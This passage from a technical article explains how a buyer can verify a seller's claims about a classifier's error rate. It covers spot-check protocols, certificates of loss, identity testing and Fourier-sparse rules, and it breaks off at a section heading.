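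The seller can fix the timing problem by publishing a commitment to the rebuilding program or the prior, including any base model, before anyone draws the data, and later opening it for the buyer to check. The seller might make many commitments and open only the most flattering one, so the buyer also needs a public record of how many there were. Correcting for K commitments adds only ln K to the numerator of the formula. For the 20-cut-off filter, a thousand commitments would raise the certificate from 1.45% to 1.52%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues similarly note that correcting for even 42 million combinations of training settings would barely have changed their certificates.

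Committing to the dataset does much less. It stops the seller from changing the messages later, but the seller may have curated them before committing. A cryptographic proof that training ran as stated doesn't rule this out either. The seller could commit to a large pool of logged messages and let a public lottery pick the training set from it, but the certificate would then cover only the pool, which the seller may also have curated.

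Someone other than the seller therefore has to draw the data. After the seller makes its commitment, a third party that the buyer trusts could collect and label 10,000 messages and give them to the seller for training. If the messages were independent and the labels correct, the bound would hold for the traffic the third party sampled, however the seller trained the filter.

A trusted third party could also hold back 207 messages and run an ordinary test, but with the training-data bound nobody has to keep anything secret. A hidden test set becomes less useful as developers see their scores and adjust their models, whereas a bound based on code length already accounts for every classifier with a short enough code. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses this to handle repeated use of the same validation data. Its bound applies to any classifier that can be rebuilt from a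 description of at most B tokens, as long as B and the vocabulary were fixed before anyone saw the data. With 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a classifier that makes no errors on 10,000 validation examples has a certified error rate of about 2.3%, however many times the developer consulted those examples. The developer has to sell the rebuilt classifier, because the guarantee applies to that one.

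## Can the developer do most of the evaluation without being trusted?

Labelling can be the main cost of a test on fresh data, especially when lawyers have to review contracts or doctors have to review X-rays. The seller has more reviewers than the buyer and wants the sale, so the buyer could ask the seller to evaluate the sample. But the seller then has a reason to report some of the classifier's mistakes as correct. The buyer can guard against this by rechecking a few of the seller's verdicts, as long as the seller can't predict which ones.

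### The spot check

For the filter that supposedly errs on at most 3% of messages, the procedure could run as follows.

1. The seller finalises the filter and gives the buyer a copy.
2. The buyer draws 59,915 messages from the company's traffic and sends them to the seller.
3. The seller evaluates every message and returns a list of verdicts, each "right" or "wrong".
4. The buyer rejects the filter if the list marks more than 3.5% of the messages "wrong".
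5. Otherwise the buyer picks 299 positions in the list at random, evaluates those messages independently, and rejects the filter if any verdict on the list is false.

Suppose the filter errs on 3% of messages and the seller is honest. The chance that it errs on more than 3.5% of the sample is at most exp(−2 × 59,915 × 0.005²), or 5%, by Hoeffding's bound. The buyer finds nothing wrong in the rechecks, and so accepts with probability at least 95%.

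Now suppose the filter errs on at least 5% of messages. By the same bound, there is at most a 5% chance that it errs on fewer than 4.5% of the sample. The seller can't influence this chance, because they finalised the filter before the buyer drew the messages. Otherwise, the sample contains at least 2,697 mistakes. A list that passes step 4 shows at most 2,097, so at least 600 of its verdicts are false, just over 1% of the list. Each random recheck therefore has at least a 1% chance of hitting a false verdict, and the probability that all 299 miss is at most 0.99^299, or just under 5%. The buyer therefore accepts a bad filter with probability at most 5% + 5% = 10%. This holds whatever the seller's computing power or knowledge, even if the seller knows the correct label of every message in advance.

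The seller must send the list before learning which 299 positions the buyer will recheck. Otherwise, the seller could report those messages honestly and lie about others. For the same reason, a buyer who always rechecked the first 299 messages would have no protection.

A seller who falsifies ten verdicts still has about a 95% chance of passing the spot check. But ten verdicts change the reported error rate by less than 0.02 percentage points. To change it by a full point, the seller would have to falsify about 600.

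As in the plain test, Hoeffding's bound requires more messages than necessary. With exact binomial probabilities, the seller has to evaluate only about 5,200 messages for the same cut-off and the same 299 rechecks. A buyer who tested the filter without the seller's help, with the same chances of a wrong decision, would have to label about 860, so the help reduces the buyer's labelling by about two thirds. Some buyers would reasonably prefer to label the 860, especially since the spot check requires sending thousands of their own messages to the seller.

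A spot check reduces the buyer's labeling much more when the tolerance gap is narrow. A buyer working alone would have to label about 64,000 messages to distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 3.2%, but 2,995 are enough with a spot check.

### From query delegation to doubly sublinear proofs

Goldwasser and colleagues called this technique query delegation, and used it to train a classifier instead of testing one. The verifier sends unlabelled inputs to the prover, who returns labels for them. The verifier compares these labels with some labelled samples of its own and, if it finds no cheating, trains on the prover's labels. It needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε labelled samples, whatever the VC dimension. For a class with VC dimension 1,000 and ε = 0.02, that is about 150 before constant factors, compared with about 2.5 million if the verifier trained alone. Since the prover can always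 slip in a few false labels, the verifier needs a training method that tolerates some, such as choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training data. The technique also assumes that every input has one correct label, which the prover can find out.

A verifier that can obtain random labelled examples, but can't get a label for a message of its choice, can hide the labelled examples among unlabelled ones. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) say that estimating a model's error rate to within η this way requires sending the prover about 1/η² unlabelled inputs and about 1/η labelled ones with their labels hidden. They consider these numbers high, and reduce them by assuming two competing provers, one of them honest. For the filter, the buyer could take 299 messages that reviewers have already labelled and shuffle them into the batch. The seller can't tell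 which they are, so the same soundness argument applies.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version with a single message. A public random string supplies the inputs, and the prover publishes their labels. Anyone who can look up the correct label of an input can later check a few of the published labels at random, without contacting the prover.

Spot checks also came out of a separate line of work on how to check a very long string without reading all of it. Suppose the string has one digit for every possible message, 1 if the filter gets the message wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If all messages are equally likely, the error rate is the share of 1s. The number of 1s is called the string's Hamming weight. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson gave an interactive proof of a string's approximate Hamming weight in 2013, but their honest prover had to read the whole string, and no seller could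 evaluate the filter on every possible message.

Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum (2025), in *Doubly Sub-Linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity*, therefore studied proofs in which the honest prover also reads only a small part of the string. In these doubly sublinear proofs, the verifier reads far less than a tester working alone would have to, and the honest prover reads not much more than that tester. For Hamming weight with tolerance ε, their verifier reads on the order of 1/ε digits. The number of digits their prover reads grows with 1/ε³, and also depends on the length of the string and the number of rounds. They asked whether the 1/ε³ could be reduced to 1/ε².

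Couteau and colleagues showed in September 2026 that the developer can do most of the evaluation without being trusted. Their prover evaluates one sample and reuses the results, whereas the earlier prover read new parts of the string for each repetition of the protocol. With g = 0.02, ignoring other factors, this reduces the prover's evaluations from 125,000 to 2,500, while the verifier makes about 50.

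They acknowledge that the simple spot check already achieves these numbers, and that their protocol's contribution is to reduce communication. The seller can replace the list of verdicts with a series of totals. In one version, the seller states the number of mistakes in the whole sample and then in each half of it. The buyer has secretly picked one message at random and chooses the half that contains it. The seller splits that half in turn, and so on until only the picked message is left, which the buyer evaluates. The totals have to add up at every split, so a false overall total forces the seller to state false totals further down. If the overall total is wrong by 1% of the sample size, the buyer catches the seller with probability at least 1%, as with one random recheck of the list. For the filter, this saves almost no communication, because repeating it 299 times, with about 16 splits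 each time, takes roughly as many bits as the list of 59,915 verdicts, which fits into 7.5 kilobytes.

Couteau and colleagues also prove that no method can use far fewer evaluations. A seller with a bad filter can send exactly what an honest seller with a good one would, so the buyer can notice only by evaluating a message on which the two filters differ. The filters differ on a share of about g of the messages, so finding one takes on the order of 1/g evaluations. The buyer and the honest seller together need on the order of 1/g² evaluations, as a lone tester does, because a lone tester could play both parts. The spot check moves most of the labelling to the seller without reducing the total.

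### The buyer still has to draw the messages

The seller cannot take over drawing the sample in the same way. The proof by Couteau and colleagues uses a case in which anyone can easily see which messages the filter gets wrong, and only their frequency is unknown. Suppose they make up 5% of the traffic. The seller can run the program that an honest seller would run if the error rate were 3%, and feed it invented data wherever it needs a sample. The buyer then gets the same replies as if the rate were 3%. The buyer can tell 3% from 5% only by sampling their own messages, as in the plain test, and a longer conversation does not reduce the number of messages needed.

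In general, if the error rates in question are at least α away from 0 and 1, and each kind of wrong decision has probability at most 2δ, the verifier must draw at least

α(1 − α)(1 − 4δ)² / (2g²)

samples. The bound weakens as α approaches zero, as it should. To distinguish a perfect filter from one with an error rate of g, about 1/g messages are enough, by the zero-failure test.

Each buyer must draw a separate sample, so the seller must evaluate a new batch for every buyer. For 100 buyers, the seller would evaluate about 520,000 messages and the buyers would recheck a total of 29,900. If the buyers all tested the filter without the seller's help, they would label a total of 86,000. The spot check makes sense for one buyer with a narrow tolerance gap, but it is wasteful for a large market.

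Many other claims about a distribution are harder to prove efficiently. Couteau and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Herman and Rothblum that rules out useful doubly sublinear proofs for many natural properties of distributions, such as having equally likely outcomes, when the parties can only draw random samples. Goldreich and Rothblum show in *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions* that such proofs exist for some properties.

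### Generated messages

The lower bound on samples applies to a buyer who can only wait for messages to arrive. If a public program generates messages from strings of random bits, the buyer and seller can both run it on any string they choose. The error rate on generated messages is then exactly the share of strings that lead to a mistake. The seller can no longer misrepresent the mix of messages, because the program fixes it and the buyer can check any string.

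The buyer sends a short seed, which both parties expand into the same long list of random strings. The seller generates and evaluates all the messages, while the buyer generates and evaluates only those picked for rechecking. The buyer therefore runs the generator on the order of 1/g times instead of 1/g². For the filter, the buyer needs 299 generated messages instead of thousands of real ones.

The short seed means the seller needs more messages, because it guarantees that any two strings on the list are independent of each other, but not that all of them are independent together. Hoeffding's bound therefore does not apply, and the weaker Chebyshev inequality requires 4/(δg²) messages, or 200,000 at δ = 0.05.

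If a public lottery picks the random strings instead, the seller can do the work once for all buyers, and each one only has to recheck a secret selection of it.

The buyer gets these savings by accepting a claim about generated messages only. A mismatch of τ between generated and real traffic shifts the overall error rate by at most τ, but it can shift the error rate within a small group much more. Couteau and colleagues bound that shift by 2τ/(β − τ), where β is the group's share of the generated messages. For a language that makes up 2% of generated traffic, with τ = 0.5%, the bound is 67 percentage points. A generator can therefore be accurate enough to certify the filter as a whole but too inaccurate to certify it on a minority language.

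### Reviewers who disagree

The spot check rejects a filter after a single false verdict, which is too strict if reviewers sometimes differ in good faith. If the seller's and the buyer's reviewers disagree on 0.5% of messages, they have only a 22% chance of agreeing on all 299 rechecked messages, so the buyer would usually reject an honest seller with a good filter.

Couteau and colleagues allow the buyer's and seller's reviewers to disagree by a limited amount, κ. For right-or-wrong verdicts, κ is the share of messages on which they disagree. For graded scores, they may differ by any amount on a share ρ of inputs and by up to γ on the rest, and κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ. The average score from the buyer's reviewers can then differ from the seller's by up to κ in either direction.

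Suppose g = 0.02 and κ = 0.005. If the seller's reviewers find that a filter errs on 3% of messages, the buyer's reviewers will find an error rate of at most 3.5%. If the seller's reviewers find 5%, the buyer's will find at least 4.5%. The gap that the buyer can observe therefore shrinks by κ at each end, to g − 2κ = 0.01.

The buyer now has to count disagreements instead of rejecting at the first one. An honest seller's verdicts differ from the buyer's on about 0.5% of messages. A seller whose filter has a 5% error rate has to report about 3%, while the buyer's reviewers would find at least 4.5%, so their verdicts differ on at least about 1.5% of messages. The buyer accepts if at most g/2, or 1%, of the rechecked verdicts differ, a threshold halfway between 0.5% and 1.5%.

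Halving the gap quadruples the number of evaluations. If η is the remaining gap, the seller's evaluations grow from the order of 1/g² to 1/η², here from 2,500 to 10,000, and the buyer's from 1/g to g/η², here from 50 to 200. These figures omit large constant factors. At 95% confidence, the published protocol requires about 1.75 million evaluations by the seller and 26,308 by the buyer. Using exact binomial probabilities reduces the buyer's number to about 1,800 if the seller makes about 60,000. But with the same allowance for disagreement and the same total chance of a wrong decision, a buyer could test the filter alone by labelling about 2,500 examples, so the seller's 60,000 evaluations hardly reduce the buyer's work in this case.

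If κ is more than half of g, no protocol works. Suppose the buyer's reviewers find a 4% error rate and the two sides disagree on 1.1% of messages. The rate by the seller's standards could be 2.9%, which the buyer must accept, or 5.1%, which the buyer must reject. The buyer's messages and labels are the same in both cases, and a seller at 5.1% can send whatever an honest seller at 2.9% would send.

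The protocol takes κ as given, and the buyer has no easy way to measure it. Comparing the two sides' verdicts is not enough, because a dishonest seller can pass off lies as differences of opinion. The certified error rate also reflects the seller's standards, so with κ = 0.005, a filter certified at under 5% could have an error rate of up to 5.5% by the judgment of the buyer's reviewers.

The protocol can be improved more when scores are graded. Two reviewers who rate outputs from 0 to 1 might always be within 0.1 of each other but rarely agree exactly. A variant of the protocol counts only differences larger than γ. With γ = 0.1, ρ = 0 and a remaining gap of 0.01, it lowers the leading factor in the buyer's workload from about 2,100 to 100.

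### Other measures

The spot check works for any yes-or-no question about a message and the filter's output, because the seller can report the answers and the buyer can recheck some of them. Couteau and colleagues show that many common measures can be calculated from the rates of "yes" answers to one or more such questions.

| Measure | Question about the filter | Rates to certify |
|---|---|---|
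| Error rate | How often is its label wrong? | 1 |
| Average robustness | How often does its label change after a small random edit to the message? | 1 |
| Calibration at one score | Of the messages it scores as 70% likely to deserve blocking, do 70% deserve it? | 2 |
| Statistical parity | Does it block equally often in two languages? | 4 |
| Equal opportunity | Does it catch the same share of bad messages in two languages? | 4 |
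| Equalized odds | Does it also block the same share of good messages in both? | 8 |

The share of an AI model's outputs that people judge harmful or useful is likewise a single rate. An average rating can also be converted to a rate. If reviewers rate outputs from 0 to 10, the buyer can pair each output with a random whole number from 1 to 10 and ask whether the rating is at least that number. The share of "yes" answers is the average rating divided by 10.

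A comparison between two languages needs four rates because the blocking rate within each language is a ratio of two shares of total traffic: the share made up of blocked messages in that language, divided by the share made up of all messages in it. Claims about rare groups therefore need many more rechecks. If a language makes up 2% of traffic, error rates of 3% and 5% within it correspond to 0.06% and 0.1% of all messages. The tolerance gap falls from 0.02 to 0.0004, and the number of rechecks rises from 299 to about 15,000.

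A buyer can avoid most of that extra reviewing if software can pick out the group. The mail server can sort messages by language before anyone reviews them, so the buyer draws 50 times as many messages but rechecks only 299. Sorting in advance doesn't help with equal opportunity, because a reviewer has to read a message to find out whether it should have been blocked.

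## Can one message prove that no much better classifier was available?

A test on fresh data, with or without the seller's help, shows how often the filter errs, but not whether another filter could have done much better. That matters on a hard task, such as catching fraudsters who keep rewording their messages to get past the filter. An error rate of 15% might be excellent there, and the buyer would pay more for the filter if the seller could prove that no other filter would do much better.

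### What the seller has to prove

PAC verification, as Goldwasser and colleagues define it, compares the seller's classifier with the best one in a hypothesis class H chosen in advance. Write L_D(H) for the lowest error rate in the class. Given a factor α of at least 1 and a slack ε, a classifier h is good enough if

L_D(h) ≤ α · L_D(H) + ε

The buyer hears from the seller, examines some samples from D, and ends up with either a classifier or a rejection. A procedure for the buyer and one for the honest seller together verify the class if, for every distribution D and every choice of ε and δ, they satisfy two conditions:

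- Completeness: with an honest seller, the buyer ends up with a good enough classifier with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: whatever the seller does, the buyer ends up with a classifier that is not good enough with probability at most δ.

Goldwasser and colleagues also require both procedures to be efficient in samples and computing time. They call the verification proper if the buyer accepts only classifiers from H.

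With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, a filter that errs on 15% of messages is good enough if the best filter in its class, H, errs on at least 14%. With α = 2 and the same ε, it is good enough if the best errs on at least 7%. Both conditions compare the filter only with others in H. If H contains only filters that use the seller's suspicion score, a filter that uses a better score could still make fewer errors than any of them.

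*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies the same kind of definition to estimates of how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour.

The buyer can measure the left side of the inequality with an ordinary test, so the hard part is the right side. The seller can prove that L_D(H) is low by producing one good classifier, but proving that it is high requires ruling out every classifier in the class.

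The buyer's own sample can be badly misleading about whether a much better filter was available. Suppose the class consists of filters with 1,000 cut-offs, one for each kind of message, and the buyer has 500 messages, all of different kinds. Some setting of the cut-offs labels all 500 correctly, even if the labels are coin flips and every filter in the class has an error rate of 50%.

### Two groups of messages that no cut-off gets right

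Goldwasser and colleagues use the name certificate of loss for a string that helps the buyer confirm that L_D(H) is at least some value. Their first example is the class of filters with a single cut-off, on a score between 0 and 1. The certificate contains two scores, a and b, with a ≤ b, which define two groups of messages:

- A: fraudulent messages that score below a
- B: harmless messages that score b or more

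It also contains a number ℓ, and claims that each group makes up a share ℓ of the traffic, say 10%.

If a filter's cut-off is below a, the filter blocks every message that scores b or more, so it is wrong about all of B. If its cut-off is a or higher, it allows every message that scores below a, so it is wrong about all of A. Every filter in the class is therefore wrong about at least 10% of messages.

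Now suppose that a, b and the cut-off of the seller's filter are all 0.5. The filter is wrong about both groups and right about everything else, so it errs on 20% of messages. Whether another cut-off would do better depends on how the messages in the two groups score. If all of A scores between 0.45 and 0.5, and no harmless message scores in that range, then a cut-off of 0.45 errs on only 10%. But if A scores close to 0 and B close to 1, with all the other messages in between, a cut-off low enough to catch A would also block all the harmless messages, and one high enough to allow B would let all the fraud through. The best possible error rate is then 20%.

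The same certificate is valid in both cases, so it cannot prove more than 10%. In the second case, no other choice of a and b would prove more either. This is where the factor α = 2 comes from.

The gap is never larger than that. Suppose the best cut-off errs on 20% of messages, with fraudulent messages below it making up 15% of traffic and harmless messages above it making up 5%. The seller starts with both a and b at the cut-off, then lowers a until A has shrunk from 15% of traffic to 10%. Fraudulent messages scoring between a and the cut-off now make up 5% of traffic. Harmless messages in that range must make up at least 5% too, because otherwise a would have been a better cut-off. The seller can therefore lower b until B has grown from 5% to 10%, without going below a. This assumes that no single score accounts for a noticeable share of traffic, though Goldwasser and colleagues also adapt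 the method to discrete scores.

To check the certificate, the buyer draws labelled messages after receiving it and measures the filter's error rate and the shares of A and B. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, 23,938 messages are enough to estimate all three to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Finding a good cut-off without the seller takes about as many samples, so the certificate doesn't save the buyer any.

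### A certificate for a thousand cut-offs

The saving appears when the filter has many cut-offs. If it has d cut-offs, one for each kind of message, the seller sends a separate a, b and ℓ for each kind. For 1,000 cut-offs, the seller sends 3,000 numbers. Each message belongs to only one kind, so the lower bounds add up, and every filter in the class has an error rate of at least the sum of the ℓs. If the claimed shares are wrong by a total of η, the true lower bound is at most η below that sum.

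Write ℓ for the sum. In the protocol that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the buyer's checks make sure, with high probability, that any accepted filter h satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ 2ℓ + ε/2 and L_D(H) ≥ ℓ − ε/4

The second inequality gives 2ℓ ≤ 2L_D(H) + ε/2. Substituting this into the first gives L_D(h) ≤ 2L_D(H) + ε, which is the definition with α = 2.

Suppose the certificate for 1,000 cut-offs claims that each of its 2,000 groups makes up 0.01% of traffic, which gives a lower bound of 10%. The buyer could estimate every share separately, but only one message in 10,000 falls into each group. With a sample of m messages, the errors in k estimated shares add up to roughly √(k/m), so keeping the total below ε takes on the order of k/ε² messages, again as many as learning requires.

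### Checking all the shares at once

The buyer only needs to know whether the whole list of shares is right. Statisticians and computer scientists call this identity testing. The tester has a complete description of one distribution and samples from another, and has to tell whether the two are equal or at least ε apart in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For distributions over k outcomes, on the order of √k/ε² samples are enough.

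The method relies on coincidences, as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. Suppose the seller's certificate is false. The filter does err on 20% of messages, but for each kind of message, all the errors lie on one side of the cut-off. Half of the 2,000 groups contain 0.02% of traffic each, and the other half are empty. If the errors lie right next to the cut-offs, another filter in the class could avoid all of them, so the claimed lower bound of 10% would be false.

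The buyer draws 2,000 messages. About 400 of them fall into the groups whether or not the certificate is true, so the buyer can't use the total to check it. But the buyer can count the pairs of messages that fall into the same group. The 2,000 messages form about two million pairs. If the certificate is true, a pair falls into the same group with probability 2,000 × 0.0001², or 1 in 50,000, so the buyer should find about 40 such pairs. If it is false, the probability is 1,000 × 0.0002², and the buyer should find about 80. These counts typically vary by about 7 and 11, so a buyer who rejects the certificate at more than 57 pairs will rarely make a mistake. This works even though most of the groups contain no message from the sample.

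Smaller lies take more messages to detect. If the true distribution is ε away from a uniform one over k outcomes, the probability that two samples match rises from 1/k to at least (1 + 4ε²)/k. A sample of m messages contains about m²/2 pairs, so a uniform distribution should produce about m²/(2k) matches, and chance varies that count by about its square root. The increase exceeds this variation once 4ε² · m²/(2k) is greater than m/√(2k), which happens when m is on the order of √k/ε². If the claimed shares are unequal, the buyer can divide the larger groups into equal parts and assign each message to a part at random.

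For the certificate, k is only 2d + 1, with two groups for each cut-off and one for everything else. Without such a grouping, identity testing would be infeasible. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) point out in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* that testing whether a distribution over n-bit strings is uniform takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, or about a quadrillion for 100-bit strings.

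The first protocol for d cut-offs, by Goldwasser and colleagues, needed on the order of √d · log d/ε⁶ samples from the buyer. For a fixed ε and a large enough d, that is far fewer than the d/ε² that learning needs. But for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.02, it is about 3.4 trillion samples before constant factors, against 2.5 million for learning. The honest seller needs even more samples, on the order of d³/ε⁴ before logarithmic factors, or about six quadrillion in this example. This is because the identity test is only guaranteed to accept a certificate that is almost exactly right, so the seller has to measure the shares much more precisely than the buyer checks them. The protocol shows that the samples needed for verification can grow more slowly with d than those needed for learning, but nobody could use it to sell this filter. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that a better identity test would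 reduce the ε⁶ to ε².

### Does the buyer need the seller?

For filters with d cut-offs, Goldwasser and colleagues rule out two simpler explanations for the saving. One is that the buyer could estimate L_D(H) without any certificate. The other is that the task is easier than ordinary learning only because α = 2 allows twice the lowest error rate.

The starting point is the problem of estimating how many different outcomes a distribution has. In a lottery with tickets of up to d colours, each colour present makes up at least 1/d of the tickets. Somebody who can only draw tickets at random has to decide whether, say, at most 20% or at least 60% of the d possible colours are present. Gregory and Paul Valiant proved in 2010 that this takes on the order of d/log d draws.

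A buyer who could estimate L_D(H) without help could solve the lottery problem. Each colour corresponds to one kind of message. To produce a message, the buyer flips a coin. On heads, the buyer draws a ticket and writes a fraudulent message of the kind matching its colour, with a low score. On tails, the buyer picks one of the d kinds uniformly at random and writes a harmless message of that kind, with a high score.

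No cut-off gets both messages of a kind right, so the best filter gives up on the rarer one. If the colour exists, its fraudulent message has a probability of at least 1/(2d), and its harmless message has a probability of exactly 1/(2d). The best filter therefore loses 1/(2d). If the colour doesn't exist, there is no fraudulent message of that kind, and the filter loses nothing. Adding up over all the kinds gives

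L_D(H) = (number of colours that exist) / (2d)

The lowest error rate in the class is 10% if 20% of the colours exist and 30% if 60% exist. Telling these rates apart without a seller therefore takes on the order of d/log d samples.

The same argument covers learning with α = 2, where the learner finds a filter with at most twice the lowest error rate, plus a small ε. To tell whether L_D(H) is at most 1/8 or at least 3/8, the buyer could train a filter this way with ε = 1/32 and measure its error rate to within 1/32. The measured rate is at most 5/16 in the first case and at least 11/32 in the second. So this kind of learning also takes on the order of d/log d samples.

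The seller helps by naming the colours and saying how common each one is. A seller who lists colours that don't exist has to understate how common the real ones are, and the buyer then draws more repeated colours than the list predicts. Checking a complete list takes about √d draws, whereas estimating the number of colours without a list takes nearly d.

### How large the saving can be

The certificate of loss loses a factor of 2 because it summarises each kind of message by only two groups. The seller can avoid this by sending a longer message. Mutreja and Shafer studied filters that block a message if its score lies in any of d intervals. In the protocol Shafer outlines in his lecture, the seller divides the range of scores into about d/ε short stretches and sends a table that describes the whole distribution of messages and labels at that level of detail. The buyer checks the table using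 identity testing.

The table is detailed enough because a filter with d intervals has at most 2d endpoints, and it labels everything in a stretch the same way unless an endpoint falls inside. If each stretch contains about ε/d of the traffic, the stretches with an endpoint inside contain at most about 2ε in total. The table therefore determines the error rate of every filter in the class to within a small multiple of ε. The buyer can calculate the lowest error rate without drawing more samples, so α = 1.

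With k = d/ε stretches, identity testing needs on the order of √k/ε² samples, which is √d/ε^2.5. The method also works for filters with d cut-offs, because such a filter blocks d intervals when the kinds of message are laid end to end on one line. For 1,000 cut-offs and ε = 0.02, the table has about 50,000 stretches with two shares each, which makes it more than 30 times as long as the certificate of loss.

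Bun and colleagues removed the remaining factor of √(1/ε). They noticed that the seller's description only has to give the right probability for each event of the form "this filter in the class is wrong". They define a distance between distributions that compares only the probabilities of such events, and use an existing test for intervals that takes on the order of √d/ε² samples. Their honest seller starts with an exact description of the distribution, though, so they don't show how many samples a real seller would need. They suspect that the seller's work can be made efficient.

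| Task | Order of the buyer's samples | For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without a seller | d/ε² | 2.5 million |
| Checking the 2020 certificate of loss (α = 2) | √d · log d/ε⁶ | 3.4 trillion |
| Checking a table of the traffic (α = 1) | √d/ε^2.5 | 560,000 |
| Checking only the events that matter (α = 1) | √d/ε² | 79,000 |

*Constant factors omitted; d is the number of cut-offs or intervals.*

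No protocol with α = 1 can improve on the last row by more than a constant factor, because that row matches the lower bound that Mutreja and Shafer proved in 2023 for every class of VC dimension d. Shafer describes the proof as a reduction from Liam Paninski's 2008 result on how many samples it takes to test whether a distribution is uniform.

For example, such a reduction can start with d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which exist by the definition of VC dimension. Suppose the traffic consists of only these inputs, all equally common, and every label is a fair coin flip. Every classifier then has a 50% error rate, and an honest seller must be able to get one accepted.

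Now suppose instead that each input has a hidden, more likely label, which it gets 53% of the time. Some classifier in the class always predicts the more likely label and errs on only 47%. With a slack of one percentage point, the buyer must not accept a classifier that errs on 50%. But a dishonest seller can act exactly as the honest seller would if the labels were fair coin flips. The buyer has to detect the difference from the samples alone, so the limit holds for any number of rounds.

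The buyer learns nothing from an input that appears only once in the sample, since its favourite is equally likely to be either label, so the buyer has to look at inputs that appear twice. The two labels agree 50% of the time with fair coins and 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.18%, with favourites. It takes about 77,000 repeats just to make this difference as large as the typical chance variation. With d = 1,000, that many repeats require about 12,400 messages. In general, the difference is proportional to ε², so the number of repeats needed grows as 1/ε⁴. Since m messages give about m²/(2d) repeats, m has to grow as √d/ε².

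For richer classes, the known savings are much smaller. Bun and colleagues also consider filters that use n different scores and block a message if it falls into any of k separate boxes. The number of samples the buyer needs grows with k^(6/7) · log^n(k), multiplied by a large power of 1/ε. This eventually grows more slowly than the number needed for learning, which grows with k. But for 1,000 boxes and two scores, the part that depends on k is almost 18,000, so the saving would appear only for an enormous number of boxes.

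### A class with almost no saving

For some classes, help from the seller hardly reduces the number of samples needed. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one such class over 2d² possible inputs. With d = 1,000, every classifier in the class labels exactly one million of the two million inputs "block" and the rest "allow". They choose the classifiers at random, but such that any two both label at most 750,000 inputs "block".

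Suppose the correct label is always "block". If all two million inputs are equally common, every classifier in the class is wrong on half of them, so an honest seller must be able to get one of these classifiers accepted. But the traffic might come only from the million inputs that one classifier blocks. That classifier would then make no errors, and the buyer would have to reject any classifier with an error rate much above zero.

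A buyer with 100 messages can't tell these cases apart. The messages will almost certainly all be different in both cases, and they are consistent with many of the classifiers in the class. A dishonest seller can therefore get the buyer to accept the same classifier whichever classifier is perfect. If ε is below 1/8, an acceptable classifier has to block more than 875,000 of the million inputs in the traffic. To be acceptable for two different perfect classifiers, it would have to block that many from each of their sets. Since it blocks only a million inputs, the two sets would have to share more than 750,000, which the construction rules out.

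To avoid this problem, the buyer needs enough messages to see repeats among the 2d² inputs, which takes a number proportional to d. Learning the class takes on the order of d · log d samples for a fixed ε, so verification saves at most a logarithmic factor. As with the √d limit, a longer conversation wouldn't help.

This result applies only to proper verification, where the buyer must end up with a classifier from the class. In the example, a filter that blocks everything is always right, but it isn't in the class. If filters from outside the class were allowed, the seller could offer that one, and the buyer could confirm its low error rate with on the order of 1/ε² samples. The same method works whenever each input has one correct label and the seller can send a usable description of the labelling rule. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how many samples the buyer needs when classifiers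 from outside the class are allowed and the labels follow no exact rule.

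## What does a conversation with the developer add?

The previous section's lower bounds on the number of samples the buyer needs hold however long the buyer and seller talk. But a conversation can give the buyer indirect access to a kind of data they don't have.

Suppose the filter sees each message as a list of n yes/no features, such as whether it contains a link or comes from a new sender. The buyer has a log of past messages with their correct labels. These messages are random samples, because the buyer didn't choose which ones arrived. The seller can also compose a message with any combination of features and work out whether a filter should block it. In learning theory, asking for the correct label of a chosen example is called a membership query. Some rules are easy to find with membership queries but seem practically impossible to find from random samples alone.

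### A rule that random samples don't reveal

The standard example is a parity rule, which blocks a message exactly if it has an odd number of the features in some secret set T. With membership queries, the seller can get the correct label for any message, and then for each variant made by flipping one of its n features. The label changes exactly when the flipped feature is in T, so n + 1 queries are enough to find T.

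Random samples are also enough to find T if every label follows the rule. Each labelled message gives one linear equation about T, and slightly more than n equations usually determine T.

Now suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong at random. For n = 100, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that 913 random labelled messages are still enough to identify T with 95% confidence. But there are 2^100 possible sets, and nobody knows how to find the right one without an enormous search. Solving the equations no longer works, because it involves adding many of them together, and the sum of 50 equations, each wrong 10% of the time, is right with probability 50.0007%. The belief that no efficient method exists is called the learning parity with noise assumption.

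Membership queries still work. Each comparison is right 82% of the time, so the seller can flip the same feature in many different messages and take the majority result.

The buyer has enough samples but not enough computing time. Having the seller label random messages, as in query delegation, would not help because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the buyer would still face the same infeasible search.

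### Fourier-sparse rules

Parity rules are artificial, but every other rule is a weighted sum of them. Write +1 for "allow" and −1 for "block", and let χ_T(x) be +1 if message x has an even number of the features in T and −1 if it has an odd number. Any labelling rule f can then be written in exactly one way as

f(x) = the sum over all sets T of f̂(T) · χ_T(x)

The weight f̂(T), called a Fourier coefficient, is the average of f(x) · χ_T(x) over all possible messages. This equals the share of messages on which f agrees with the parity χ_T minus the share on which it disagrees. A rule is t-sparse if at most t of its coefficients are nonzero.

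For example, take the rule "block if the message has a link and comes from a new sender", and call these features 1 and 2. It equals

½ + ½χ_{1} − ½χ_{1,2} + ½χ_{2}

A message with both features gets ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, and any other message gets +1. With 100 features, only four of the 2^100 coefficients are nonzero. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the class of Fourier-sparse rules includes decision trees and several kinds of shallow circuit.

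Random samples are enough to estimate any one coefficient. By Hoeffding's inequality, averaging f(x) · χ_T(x) over 738 samples gives it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Finding the large coefficients is harder. Goldreich and Levin's 1989 algorithm finds them with membership queries, so the seller could run it and send the buyer a list of sets. Extra sets on the list would do no harm, because the buyer would estimate their coefficients as close to zero. But a dishonest seller could leave out an important set, and the buyer would not notice that a better filter existed.

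### The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol

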